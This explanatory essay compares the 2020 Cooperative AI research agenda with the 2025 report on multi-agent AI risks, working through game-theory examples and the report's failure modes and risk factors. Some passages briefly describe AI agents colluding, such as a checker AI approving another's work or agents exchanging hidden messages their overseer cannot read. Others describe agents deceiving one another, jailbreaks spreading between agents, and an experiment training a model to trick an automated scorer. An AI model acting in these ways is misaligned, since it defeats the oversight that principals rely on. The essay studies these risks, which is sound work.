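# From Cooperative Capabilities to Multi-Agent Risks: the 2020 Cooperative AI Agenda and the 2025 Risk Report Compared

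## The two documents and the game theory they share

Cooperative AI is AI research meant to help people, machines and organisations find ways to improve their joint welfare. Its problems range from everyday ones, such as two cars meeting at a junction or several people scheduling a meeting, to trade, peace and pandemic preparation. In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and seven co-authors published "Open Problems in Cooperative AI" (the 2020 agenda), in which they asked AI researchers to build four capabilities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In February 2025, Hammond, Chan and colleagues published "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (the 2025 report), which classifies the failures of groups of AI agents as miscoordination, conflict or collusion and identifies seven risk factors behind them.

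The two lists look quite different, but both draw on the same few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose.

### Authors, sponsors and readers

Dafoe, Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel wrote the 2020 agenda, which is dated 15 December 2020. They worked at DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI, then part of the University of Oxford) and the University of Waterloo in Canada. The paper developed alongside *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (2020), which Graepel, Amodei and colleagues organised at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop took place three days before the agenda's date. Four of its nine organisers (Bachrach, Dafoe, Graepel and Larson) also co-wrote the agenda, which includes the workshop's statement of aims as an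 appendix.

The 2020 agenda was aimed first at machine-learning researchers. The call for papers, NeurIPS's *Cooperative AI*, invited work on topics including multi-agent learning, negotiating agents and commitment problems. An extended abstract of the agenda, on GovAI's web page *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, describes its authors as "especially impressed by and immersed in" deep learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). So they wanted training environments in which agents need cooperative skill to succeed, can learn it, and can be measured on it. They also hoped to draw in economists, political scientists and psychologists.

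According to GovAI, the paper led to the creation of a $15 million foundation. This is the Cooperative AI Foundation, which went public in a *Nature* commentary of 4 May 2021. The University of Waterloo lists that commentary's authors: four of the agenda's eight, with Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz. The money came from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit. (The foundation's site now names Macroscopic Ventures as the backer.)

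The Cooperative AI Foundation, which exists because of the 2020 agenda, released the 2025 report on 19 February 2025 as its Technical Report #1. The report has 44 authors from about thirty institutions and a main text of 48 pages, excluding appendices and references. In its announcement, *New Report*, the foundation presented it as a basis for further research and a guide for policymakers, whom the 2020 workshop had not tried to reach.

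Three of the eight 2020 authors are also listed as authors on the 2025 report. Hughes and Leibo, with Jesse Clifton, led its section on conflict, and Larson advised on conflict and private information. Dafoe appears in the acknowledgements, and both Dafoe and Graepel are trustees of the foundation. The report is therefore not an independent assessment of the agenda. According to a note on its first page, its 44 authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

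### Agents and principals

Hammond and colleagues use the word *agent* only for AI systems that are relatively autonomous, self-sufficient and goal-directed, though they concede that the line between agents and other AI systems is not always clear. A program that suggests a reply to an email is a borderline case at best, while one that reads the inbox, decides which messages need an answer and sends the answers is an agent. The *principal* is the person, company or other body the agent acts for.

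A *multi-agent system* is a set of agents that interact and adapt to one another. The number of principals, meaning the people or organizations the agents act for, matters because it affects whether the agents' goals conflict. If one firm sets twenty agents to work on one piece of software, they can all have the same goal. If a customer's shopping agent haggles with a shop's sales agent, the two principals are the customer and the shop, who disagree about the price.

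Dafoe and colleagues (2020) call getting an agent to want what its own principal wants a "vertical" problem, which belongs to alignment research. Cooperative AI is mostly about the "horizontal" problem between principals, and it takes the agents' basic preferences as given. Hammond and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same boundary, leaving out any risk that would arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system.

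Alignment can be set aside here because even perfect alignment would not remove conflicts between the parties that agents represent. If the shop's agent wanted exactly what the shop wants, and the customer's agent exactly what the customer wants, the shop and the customer would still disagree, with two very capable agents negotiating for them. Hammond and colleagues go further and argue that capable, aligned agents can bring about disasters even when their objectives are very nearly the same.

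### How far interests agree

In game theory, a *game* is any situation with a set of players, a set of actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number, not necessarily an amount of money, that measures how much the player wants the resulting outcome.

In a *common-interest game*, all players rank the outcomes identically. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from merely wanting "the same thing". Two agents who both want a prize that only one can win have opposed interests, whereas team-mates who win or lose it together have a common interest. Humans' interests rarely align completely (even team-mates care who scores), but a designer can give two programs exactly the same goal, so the category is much less of an idealisation for AI than for people.

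In a game of *pure conflict*, whatever is good for one player is bad for the other. Chess is the usual example. Game theorists also use the terms zero-sum and constant-sum for games where the payoffs always add up to the same total. Two players in such a game have nothing to gain by cooperating.

Everything in between is a *mixed-motive game*. Buyer and seller both prefer a deal to no deal and disagree about the terms.

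Mixed motives are the normal case, at least in theory. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) cites a catalogue of the simplest games, in which two players each have two actions and rank the four outcomes. Of the 144 distinct games of this kind, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by combining against the third.

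AI research had concentrated on the exceptional case of pure conflict. Dafoe and co-authors counted citations and found that around 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers were to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics papers and 4% in other multi-agent research. They sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which they called a rough proxy, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide enough that a fair amount of mis-sorting would not erase it.

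There was a good technical reason for the preference, and it involves the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least a certain payoff whatever the opponent does. Programmers can also compute such a strategy efficiently, and it does not matter which equilibrium they find, because all of them give the same guarantee. So a laboratory can build a superb poker program without considering who its opponents will be.

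The guarantee does not hold outside pure conflict. How well a strategy performs then depends on the strategies other players use. For example, everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right, but a driver who has perfected one is dangerous among people who follow the other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, worked through

The standard example of a mixed-motive game gone wrong is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). One might picture two fishing fleets on a shared stock, where C means keeping to the agreed catch and D means overfishing. These are the payoffs in the 2020 agenda, with Row's first in each cell and Column's second:

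| | Column plays C | Column plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays C** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Row plays D** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets −0.5 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. Row therefore gains 0.5 by defecting, whatever Column does. The game is symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies to Column. Both defect and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had cooperated.

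Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game. At (D, D), switching alone lowers a player's payoff from 0 to −0.5. At (C, C), it raises the payoff from 1 to 1.5, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the other two cells, the player who cooperated would do better by defecting.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no player can do better without another doing worse. (D, D) is not on it, because (C, C) is better for both. The other three cells are all on the frontier, including the two in which one player exploits the other, because moving from (C, D) to (C, C), for example, would lower Column's payoff by half a point. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome of a mixed-motive game that falls short of the frontier. Under that definition, mutual overfishing is conflict but one fleet exploiting the other is not, since the frontier measures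 efficiency rather than fairness.

In a *social dilemma*, any number of players each do what is best for themselves, and the result is worse for everyone than if they had cooperated. Examples include overfishing and countries undercutting one another's regulations.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a useful test case because both players already know all the payoffs. However long they talked beforehand, each would still do better by breaking any promise to cooperate. Dafoe and co-authors concluded that better understanding and communication cannot help here, and that the game itself has to change.

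One such change is a conditional commitment. Suppose Row can bind itself to play C if and only if Column plays C. Column then chooses between (C, C), with a payoff of 1, and (D, D), with a payoff of 0, so it picks (C, C).

Another is repetition. Suppose the two fleets meet every season with no fixed end, each values next season's payoff at a fraction *d* of this season's, and each cooperates until the first betrayal, then defects forever. Cooperating throughout is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + … = 1/(1 − *d*). Betraying now brings 1.5 once and then nothing. Cooperating is at least as good when 1/(1 − *d*) is at least 1.5, which means *d* is at least one third. So with these payoffs, even quite impatient players can sustain cooperation.

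The two sides may still not cooperate, because defecting in every season is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and the arithmetic does not determine which equilibrium they reach. If both sides know which season is the last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. That removes the reason to cooperate in the season before, and so on back to the first.

### From agents that play games to agents that talk

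When Dafoe and co-authors wrote, the celebrated multi-agent programs played go, poker and StarCraft II. Researchers who cared about cooperation were training agents in games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players can help one another only through a limited supply of hints. Such an agent typically could do little outside its own game. In one line of research, agents invented their own codes to communicate, but these usually lacked the basic structure of human language. A *language-model agent*, which is built on a large language model and acts through text and software tools, can already talk and plan with a partner it has never met. Hammond and colleagues expected this to reduce the number of failures caused simply by agents' inability to communicate. They also described groups of advanced agents as "still relatively rare" in February 2025.

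By late 2026 that description is only partly true. Virani's *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and had an answer 88 hours later. But those agents all had the same principal. *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a June 2026 call for research proposals from the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, says that most current use also involves teams of agents under a single actor, though more mixed populations are beginning to appear.

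*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". It reports that agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with separate goals.

Forecasts go well beyond this. Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, saw a new economic layer forming in which agents transact faster than people can supervise, and Google DeepMind, in *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), expects millions of agents from different organisations to be interacting "soon". These are the views of companies that build agents and bodies that fund research on them, not counts. The funders and Anthropic agree that large teams with a single principal already exist,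 while the horizontal problem, with many principals who want different things, has only begun to arrive outside laboratories. This is slightly awkward for the theory, because the 2020 agenda placed the horizontal problem at the heart of the field.

Between 2020 and 2025, the agents changed but the game theory stayed the same, and the emphasis moved from skills to dangers. Hammond and colleagues say much the same, explaining that they concentrate on how failures happen and less on the capabilities needed to prevent them. It is unclear what this shift shows about the work done in between. Attempts to build those capabilities may have gone badly, or agents may have acquired them in some other way and the capabilities proved insufficient. The 2025 report may also have focused on risks simply because they were its subject, whatever had happened in the laboratories.

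## The 2020 agenda: four capabilities to build

Dafoe and colleagues devoted most of the 2020 paper to four capabilities they wanted researchers to build. They began with the situations in which agents might need these capabilities, which they called *cooperative opportunities*. In these situations, agents may be able to gain together or avoid losing together.

### Sorting cooperation problems

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* sorts cooperative opportunities by how much the agents' interests align, who is cooperating, and whose welfare the researcher is considering.

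*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues that machine learning has paid too much attention to pure conflict, where agents' interests are completely opposed, and offers a citation count as evidence. The count suggests that machine learning gives pure conflict more attention than other fields do. It doesn't show that most multi-agent work in machine learning concerned games like chess and poker, because some 85–90% of the field's multi-agent citations went to other work.

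Keywords also don't show why one paper cites another. Research on poker produced counterfactual regret minimisation, a method in which a program learns from how much better it would have done with other choices. Other researchers later used it to improve results in mixed-motive games. If they cited the poker work, the citation would probably count as interest in pure conflict.

Cooperation also depends on whether the participants are people or programs. Programs can exchange far more data than people can, but they may work well only with partners that behave in a very particular way. For example, self-driving cars that coped well with one another have struggled with human drivers who inch forward at a junction.

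Finally, a researcher can take the *individual perspective* and help one agent reach its own goals among other agents, as when a carmaker works out how its car should merge into traffic. Or they can take the *planner perspective* and try to raise the welfare of a whole population, usually by changing the rules, as when a city designs a congestion charge. Understanding, communication and commitment mostly serve the individual perspective, and institutions serve the planner perspective.

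### Preferences taken as given, and principals side by side

Dafoe and colleagues wanted a precise scope for their field so that it would not blur into related ideas such as aligned or trustworthy AI. Two of their decisions about scope affect everything that follows.

Taking agents' preferences as given keeps the problem well defined: once the agents and their preferences are fixed, one can say which outcomes would leave them all better off. The price is that it sets aside an obvious remedy, which is to train agents that bear no spite or that care about the other side's welfare. (And "given" doesn't mean "known". Finding out what another agent wants turns out to be one of the harder parts of understanding.)

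The agenda also separates horizontal problems, which arise between principals, from vertical ones, which arise between an agent and its principal. In the vertical case, the human has priority over the machine. If alignment succeeds, the two have a pure common interest, and if it fails, the human needs some means of control. Bargaining, trust and credible promises play a small part either way. They are central between principals, where nobody has automatic priority.

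Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) formalized this distinction mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a *delegation game*, each principal hands all its choices to one agent, and the agents and principals have separate payoffs. The vertical problem is *control*, or how well each agent's actions serve its principal, and the horizontal problem is *cooperation* among the agents. Either can fail because preferences differ or because agents lack competence.

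In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beach road, and each car's preferences match its passenger's exactly. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway alone and 3 if the other car takes it too. It gets 2 for taking the beach road alone and 0 if they both do. The motorway is the better choice whatever the other car does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both cars take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beach road, each passenger would average 4.

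So perfect alignment leaves both passengers worse off than they could have been. Sourbut and colleagues proved that such losses can be arbitrarily large, even when both agents share their principals' preferences and pursue them flawlessly. They concluded that good outcomes generally require solving both problems, in preferences and in competence. The 2020 boundary is therefore a reasonable way to divide research but a poor predictor of how a real system will turn out, since failures on either side harm the principals.

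### Why there are four

Dafoe and colleagues introduced the capabilities through a series of small games, in which the solution to one is not enough to solve the next.

In the game that requires only understanding, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose to work on problem C or problem D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row gets 1 if they choose the same problem, whichever it is, −0.1 if it is alone on C, and 0 if it is alone on D. If Row doesn't know Column's preferences and thinks the chance of Column choosing C is below about 52%, Row does better to choose D. Column chooses C, so Row gets 0 and Column gets 0.5. If Row knows Column's preferences, it chooses C too, and both get 1.

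In the *Stag Hunt*, knowing the preferences is not enough. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. These are the agenda's payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Suppose Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability *p*. Hunting stag is then worth *p* − 1.2(1 − *p*), or 2.2*p* − 1.2, and hunting hare is worth 0. Hunting stag is the better choice only if *p* is above 1.2/2.2, about 55%. A hunter who thinks there is a 50% chance that the other will hunt stag should therefore hunt hare, even though both would prefer to hunt stag together and both know it.

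Talk helps here because Row's promise to hunt stag is *self-committing*. If Column believes it, Column does best by hunting stag too, and Row then does best by keeping the promise. Row also has no reason to lie, because a player who hunts hare gets 0 whatever the other does.

Language models behave much as this analysis predicts. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play a four-player Stag Hunt. The models never cooperated without communication, but their cooperation rate was 96.7% when each could send a single word beforehand. In groups made up of two pairs, each pair from one model family, communication raised the rate from 52.2% to 100%.

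The failure to coordinate without talking is less surprising with four players than it would be with two. If the payoffs in the table applied to four hunters who all had to turn up to catch the stag, and each turned up independently of the others, hunting stag would be the better choice only if each of the other three were at least 82% likely to come.

Talk is less useful when interests clash. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve and may ignore what the other announces. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, talk doesn't help at all, and the players need commitment or an institution to cooperate.

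"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" connects these four capabilities to a claim from social science that rational agents fail to cooperate either because they lack information or because they cannot make credible promises and threats. Understanding and communication address the lack of information, and commitment addresses the lack of credibility. Institutions can provide information or credibility when agents can't manage it by themselves.

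### Understanding

Dafoe and colleagues said that an agent *understands* a situation if its behaviour adequately takes account of what its actions will lead to, what others will do, or the beliefs and preferences behind others' behaviour, even if the agent doesn't reason about any of these. A strategy that evolution or trial and error has adapted to its environment therefore also counts.

Even a lone agent has to understand the world, but when there are other agents, it can also learn from what their actions reveal. For instance, an investor and an entrepreneur may each know too little to risk starting a business, even though their combined knowledge would show that it is worthwhile. If they can't trust what the other says, they may have to rely on *costly signals*, which are actions that are too hard to fake. The standard example is getting a good grade in a hard course.

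The need to predict behaviour makes cooperation harder to start than to sustain. Agents that already cooperate learn from experience that the arrangement works, while those that don't must imagine a better arrangement or stumble upon it. Strategies that are easy to understand also help. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. It punishes betrayal and forgives quickly, and a partner can soon work out the pattern.

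Observation alone will seldom reveal another agent's strategy, since there are too many possible strategies and agents may have reasons to hide theirs. Knowing the agent's preferences would help, but those are hard to infer too. In the Alignment Newsletter, DeepMind researcher Rohin Shah described an example by Jesse Clifton. One player proposes how to split $10. The other accepts, or refuses and leaves both with nothing. Suppose the second player has always refused anything under $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers, or it may have committed itself to refusing unfair splits. Both explanations fit every past game. But in a one-off game, a player who cared only about reputation would accept $1, while a committed player would refuse it. A proposer who offers $1 because it wrongly assumes the other player cares only about reputation gets nothing.

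*Recursive beliefs* are beliefs about other agents' beliefs, which may themselves be about the first agent's beliefs, and so on. A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Common knowledge usually helps people coordinate, but *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* gives a case where it does harm. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a fixed last round, reasoning backward from the end destroys cooperation, but each earlier round requires one more layer of knowledge about what the other player knows. With too few layers, the reasoning stops before it reaches the current round and cooperation can survive, so knowing more about each other can leave both players worse off.

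### Communication

Messages mean nothing without *common ground*, the background knowledge that sender and receiver share. Building more of it takes more effort at the start but allows richer messages later. Scuba divers use a few hand signals, each with one exact meaning, while American Sign Language takes far longer to learn but can express almost anything. In 2020, Dafoe and colleagues thought that common ground between humans and machines was perhaps the greatest challenge in this area, and it is where language models have since made the most obvious difference.

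*Bandwidth* is how much information a channel carries in a given time, and *latency* is how long a message takes to arrive. Both affect how much agents must decide for themselves. Messages between Earth and Mars take 3 to 23 minutes, so NASA's engineers give the Perseverance rover general guidance and leave the detailed steering to it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the US and Soviet governments later set up the Moscow–Washington hotline to communicate faster.

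"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" treats teaching as a form of communication, because an agent that passes on a skill creates new opportunities for joint gains. Training a program to teach is hard because nobody can tell how good a lesson was until the student has learned from it. According to the paper, AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, go and shogi, would be much more useful if people could learn directly from its inner workings.

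All of this gets harder when agents have mixed motives, because they may gain by deceiving each other. One response is to design the rules so that honesty is in each agent's interest. For example, if the winner of a sealed-bid auction pays the second-highest bid, bidders gain nothing by misstating what the item is worth to them, because their own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay. Another is to use cryptography, which can let medical researchers learn from patients' records without seeing the records.

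### Commitment and institutions

Information doesn't help much if people can't rely on each other's promises. Before a pandemic, governments may sincerely agree to share medical supplies, then face strong pressure to keep them once people start dying. Commitment devices, such as reputations, contracts and trusted hardware, can make promises more credible. Dafoe and colleagues wanted AI researchers to develop languages for writing commitments, and algorithms to work out which commitments are worth making.

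The agenda's "capabilities" also include things that no agent can acquire through training, such as tamper-proof hardware and legal systems, even though most of the authors came from a field whose main method is to train agents.

This is clearest with *institutions*, which the 2020 agenda defines as the beliefs, norms or rules that determine the game people are playing. A *convention*, such as driving on the left, persists because everyone expects it. A *norm* adds informal rewards and punishments. Formal institutions assign roles and powers. One kind can grow into another. For example, users of a file-sharing network may refuse to share with people who never share, and the network's designers may later build in slower service for those people.

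Some institutions are *decentralised*, with no trusted authority. For these, researchers have to find out which norms will emerge among agents, which norms would be good, and how agents can apply them to new partners. Other institutions are *centralised*, and for these the agenda draws on two bodies of theory. *Social choice theory* studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result, Arrow's theorem, is that in general no voting rule short of dictatorship satisfies a small set of reasonable conditions. *Mechanism design* looks for rules under which self-interested people find it best to be honest, as in the auction above.

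*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* suggests giving an AI system people's requirements for an institution and letting it design the rules. It also notes that people may trust a simple voting system partly because they can see how it works, and that a learned system might lose that trust even if it gives better results.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also cites the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem. If he is right, agents that understand and communicate very well would still have the more important problem left to solve.

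### The harm that cooperation can do

The paper contains a section on the potential downsides of cooperative skill, which may harm people outside the cooperating group. Reputation systems on the dark web help criminals trust one another, and bidders in an auction can collude to cheat the seller. Societies often depend on people *not* cooperating. For example, they forbid students to share answers in an exam and firms to fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues cited research suggesting that pricing algorithms might make collusion between firms more likely, even without explicit communication.

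Each capability also has a coercive use. Understanding someone partly means knowing their weak points. An agent that can make honest messages believable may also be able to make lies believable. Whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible, and knowing how institutions work can help someone secure obedience.

A Cooperative AI Foundation staff member had this worry on first reading the list and wrote in *Cooperative AI: Three things that confused me as a beginner* that it "sounds dangerous". The post argues that others are developing these capabilities anyway, so Cooperative AI should study them and aim for *differential development*, advancing the beneficial uses while holding back the harmful ones.

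That may be difficult, because cooperation often works partly through coercion and rivalry. A contract holds because each party accepts a penalty for breaking it. Competition between groups has been one of the main causes of cooperation within them. Pitting teams of agents against each other may therefore be a good way to teach teamwork, but it will probably teach aggression too.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless proposed as a baseline that large, widely shared increases in cooperative skill usually do more good than harm. They argued that cooperation benefits the cooperators by definition, and that these benefits will often outweigh any harm to outsiders, which is a secondary effect. They admitted that this depends on the circumstances.

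"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train and neither pulls ahead, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. Coercive gains cancel out only if both sides improve at about the same rate, so a customer whose shopping agent is a year behind the shop's sales agent isn't protected. For destructive abilities, the paper relies on deterrence and cites the restraint of nuclear powers, but a single case is limited evidence.

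Their third argument was that, historically, cells combined into organisms and tribes into states, and the larger structures seem to have done better than small, parasitic or rivalrous ones. But they had just said that competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so the record of which groups won is not much evidence about the welfare of those that lost.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" presented its remedies mostly as questions for further research, such as whether researchers could identify skills that help cooperation more than coercion. It suggested trusted mediators, hardware that verifies observations, and norms against lying. It also said that contracts, which need everyone's consent, might be safer than commitments that one agent can make alone, and it proposed tests of how inclined an agent is to coerce others.

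Another candidate was *cheap talk*, meaning messages that are free to send and bind nobody, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't help it. Madmoun and Lahlou found a problem with this in a different game, in which four models decided over ten rounds how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6, and the models could also pay to punish one another. Talk raised contributions from 48% to 71% of the maximum but lowered the average payoff from 184.4 to 127.5. The option to ignore messages did not protect the senders. According to Madmoun and Lahlou, agents that signalled cooperative intentions became targets for exploitation and punishment.

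When the experimenters multiplied the pot by four instead, talk raised contributions from 55% to 100% and payoffs from 457.9 to 480. If four players share the pot equally, as is usual in such games, a contributor gets back 0.4 of each token at the lower multiplier and the whole token at the higher one, so talk helped when contributing involved no loss.

### Could the agenda fail?

Dafoe and colleagues set no target score or deadline, and did not say what result would show that their programme had failed. They came closest when they called for training environments in which cooperative skills can be measured. That requirement is sensible for an experiment, but it does not specify how much cooperation would be enough, or with which partners.

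For a single game, Sourbut and colleagues measured the gap between the best average welfare the principals could have had and the average welfare they got. For the two cars, the gap is 4 − 3 = 1. There is no such measure for a research field. The 2020 agenda described a field as a bet on which conversations will be productive, and its aims were a common goal, a shared vocabulary and closer contact between AI researchers and other scientists. It could achieve these aims without making any agent more cooperative.

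The 2021 *Nature* commentary held that cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI, according to the Cheriton School of Computer Science's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature about the need* (2021). Shah, reviewing the commentary in the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with its goals but doubted its method. Shah suggested that it might be better to fine-tune a large language model to be cooperative using human judgments than to train many agents together by reinforcement learning.

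The Stag Hunt experiment counts somewhat against the prediction. Its general-purpose models had no special training for the game, and one word was enough for them to coordinate, though they had very likely read about the Stag Hunt, a textbook example. The common-pot game supports the prediction more, since communication led the same kind of model to a worse result. Whether the prediction holds depends largely on what cooperative intelligence means. Other AI research did produce fluent communication, but this didn't reliably lead to good joint outcomes.

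Researchers were still discussing what to measure after the 2025 report appeared. *Why another round of prisoner's dilemma is unlikely to be helpful* proposes working out which properties of agents cause which outcomes when they interact, then testing agents for those properties, and it gives an "initial list" of candidates. The 2020 agenda named four broad capabilities but did not establish how much cooperation a given level of each produces. Until someone does, a high score for understanding might come from an agent that cooperates well, or from one that reasons backward from the last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and defects from the start.

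## The 2025 report: three failures and seven risk factors

Hammond and colleagues start with what goes wrong in groups of agents, then consider which skills or rules might help. They sort failures by whether we want the agents to cooperate or compete, and by whether the agents' goals are identical, partly shared or completely opposed.

### Six combinations and an empty cell

Two possible answers to one question and three to the other give six combinations:

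| | Identical goals | Partly shared goals | Opposed goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **We want cooperation** | Miscoordination | Conflict | (empty) |
| **We want competition** | Collusion | Collusion | Collusion |

When the designers want cooperation and the agents have identical goals, every agent agrees on the best outcome, and the agents *miscoordinate* to the extent that they fall short of it. Two rescue robots might search the same building, for example, while nobody searches the one next door.

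If the goals only partly overlap, there may be no outcome that everyone likes best, so the standard is the Pareto frontier instead. *Conflict*, in this sense, includes wars, lawsuits and overfishing.

The empty cell is for agents with completely opposed goals whom we want to cooperate. Every outcome of such a game is already on the frontier, so cooperation can't improve on any of them for everyone. The classification still covers war, which counts as conflict because it arises in a mixed-motive game. Two states that want the same province have opposed interests in who gets it, but both would rather settle the matter without losing soldiers and money.

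*Collusion* is any unwanted cooperation between agents that we want to compete. Lawyers and economists usually use the word for secret dealings between rivals who would otherwise compete. Hammond and colleagues also apply it to simple pricing programs, which can hardly be said to have intentions, and to agents that share a goal and so have no reason to compete. If one AI system checks another's work and both have the goal of getting it approved, the checker's approval is collusion. Two agents with completely opposed goals can't gain by colluding, but some agents in a larger group can. For example, two poker players who secretly share their cards can take money from a third.

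The line between identical and partly shared goals is blurry in practice. Two self-driving cars with different owners don't have exactly the same goal, since each would like to arrive first. Hammond and colleagues still discuss them under miscoordination, because a crash would harm both far more than overtaking could benefit either. But Sourbut and colleagues imagined two cars that are in conflict, because both crowd onto the motorway when they would do better to take turns. So the same pair of cars might miscoordinate at a junction and be in conflict over the route.

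Sorting failures by goals helps predict which problems better AI will solve. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents may be better at pursuing goals that clash with the outcome we want.

### Seven risk factors

A *risk factor* is a mechanism that can bring about these failures, largely whatever the agents want. There are seven:

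- *Information asymmetries*: some agents know things that matter to a joint decision and others don't, either because the knowledge is hard to pass on or because its owners prefer to keep it.
- *Network effects*: a small change in one agent, or in who is connected to whom, can greatly change how the whole group behaves.
- *Selection pressures*: training favours some traits over others, as do developers' and users' later choices about which agents to keep, and some of the favoured traits are undesirable.
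- *Destabilising dynamics*: agents that keep adapting to one another can get into feedback loops or become unpredictable.
- *Commitment and trust*: agents miss joint gains because others can't rely on their promises, or do harm because others believe their threats.
- *Emergent agency*: a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has alone, as a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could build.
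- *Multi-agent security*: large numbers of connected agents give attackers new methods and new targets.

Each factor can contribute to more than one kind of failure, and information asymmetries can contribute to all three. They can cause miscoordination if the two rescue robots can't send each other their positions in time and so search the same building. They can cause conflict if a buyer's agent and a seller's agent don't know each other's limits, so each holds out for a better price and they lose a deal that would have suited both. They can also make it easier for two agents to collude through hidden messages, if the agents share background knowledge that their overseer lacks.

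Hammond and colleagues say that the seven categories are "neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive". In their example, an information asymmetry starts a conflict, destabilising dynamics escalate it, and a lack of trust keeps the parties from ending it. This overlap seems harmless to me in a list of causes. Smoking and high blood pressure are separate causes of heart disease even though many patients have both.

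A more serious problem is that some entries on the list are not causes of the three failures. Hammond and colleagues also use the risk factors to discuss what goes wrong when agents are incompetent or easy to attack, whatever their goals. If one infected agent passes malicious instructions to a thousand others, that is already a bad outcome, even if no miscoordination, conflict or collusion follows.

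### What gets in, and how each entry works

The report covers only risks that emerge, become much more challenging or change in kind when there are several agents. Collusion emerges because it requires at least two agents. *Distributional shift*, in which a system performs poorly because conditions differ from those in its training, becomes more challenging because other agents keep changing the conditions. *Jailbreaking*, or tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, changes in kind when each compromised agent passes the trick on, so that it spreads like a computer worm.

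"Much more challenging" is a matter of degree, so the rule leaves room for judgement. For example, the report includes deception under the heading of information asymmetries, even though a single AI system can deceive a single person. When there are several agents, they may also deceive one another, at the expense of one another's principals.

The three entries on failure modes and seven on risk factors all have the same format. Each begins with a definition, describes instances of the problem, and ends with directions for research. Boxed case studies illustrate all but one of the entries.

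A typical entry, on selection pressures, defines them as forces that determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear. For today's AI systems, the main force is *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts a model to do better on its training objective.

First, competition may favour bad dispositions such as spite, because an agent can succeed by harming the others if developers keep whichever agents do better than the rest. Second, agents may learn bad habits from human data, such as the "fixed-pie error" of assuming that one side's gain in a negotiation must be the other's loss. Third, agents that keep exploiting one another's weaknesses may push one another to develop dangerous capabilities.

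The case study describes an experiment in which successful strategies passed from one generation of language models to the next. Cooperation held up among copies of Claude but not among copies of GPT-4 or Gemini. The entry then suggests five research directions, including testing agents with more varied partners and studying whether rewarding them for relative performance makes them more prone to conflict.

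Although the 2025 report is about risks, its ten entries name more research directions (40) than instances of problems (33). Many of these directions develop directly from the 2020 agenda.

### Thirteen case studies

Hammond and colleagues wanted to ground each risk in real events, earlier research or new experiments. They ran new experiments for three of their thirteen case studies (1, 7 and 13) because they could find neither a suitable historical example nor a published result.

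In Case Study 1, language models trained on different countries' traffic rules had to make way for an ambulance in 40 simulations. Case Study 7 measured how many facts survived when a model repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles. In Case Study 13, a model trained on 120 synthetic documents about ways to trick other models wrote film reviews for an automated scorer. These experiments were small and used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which were already old when the report came out in February 2025.

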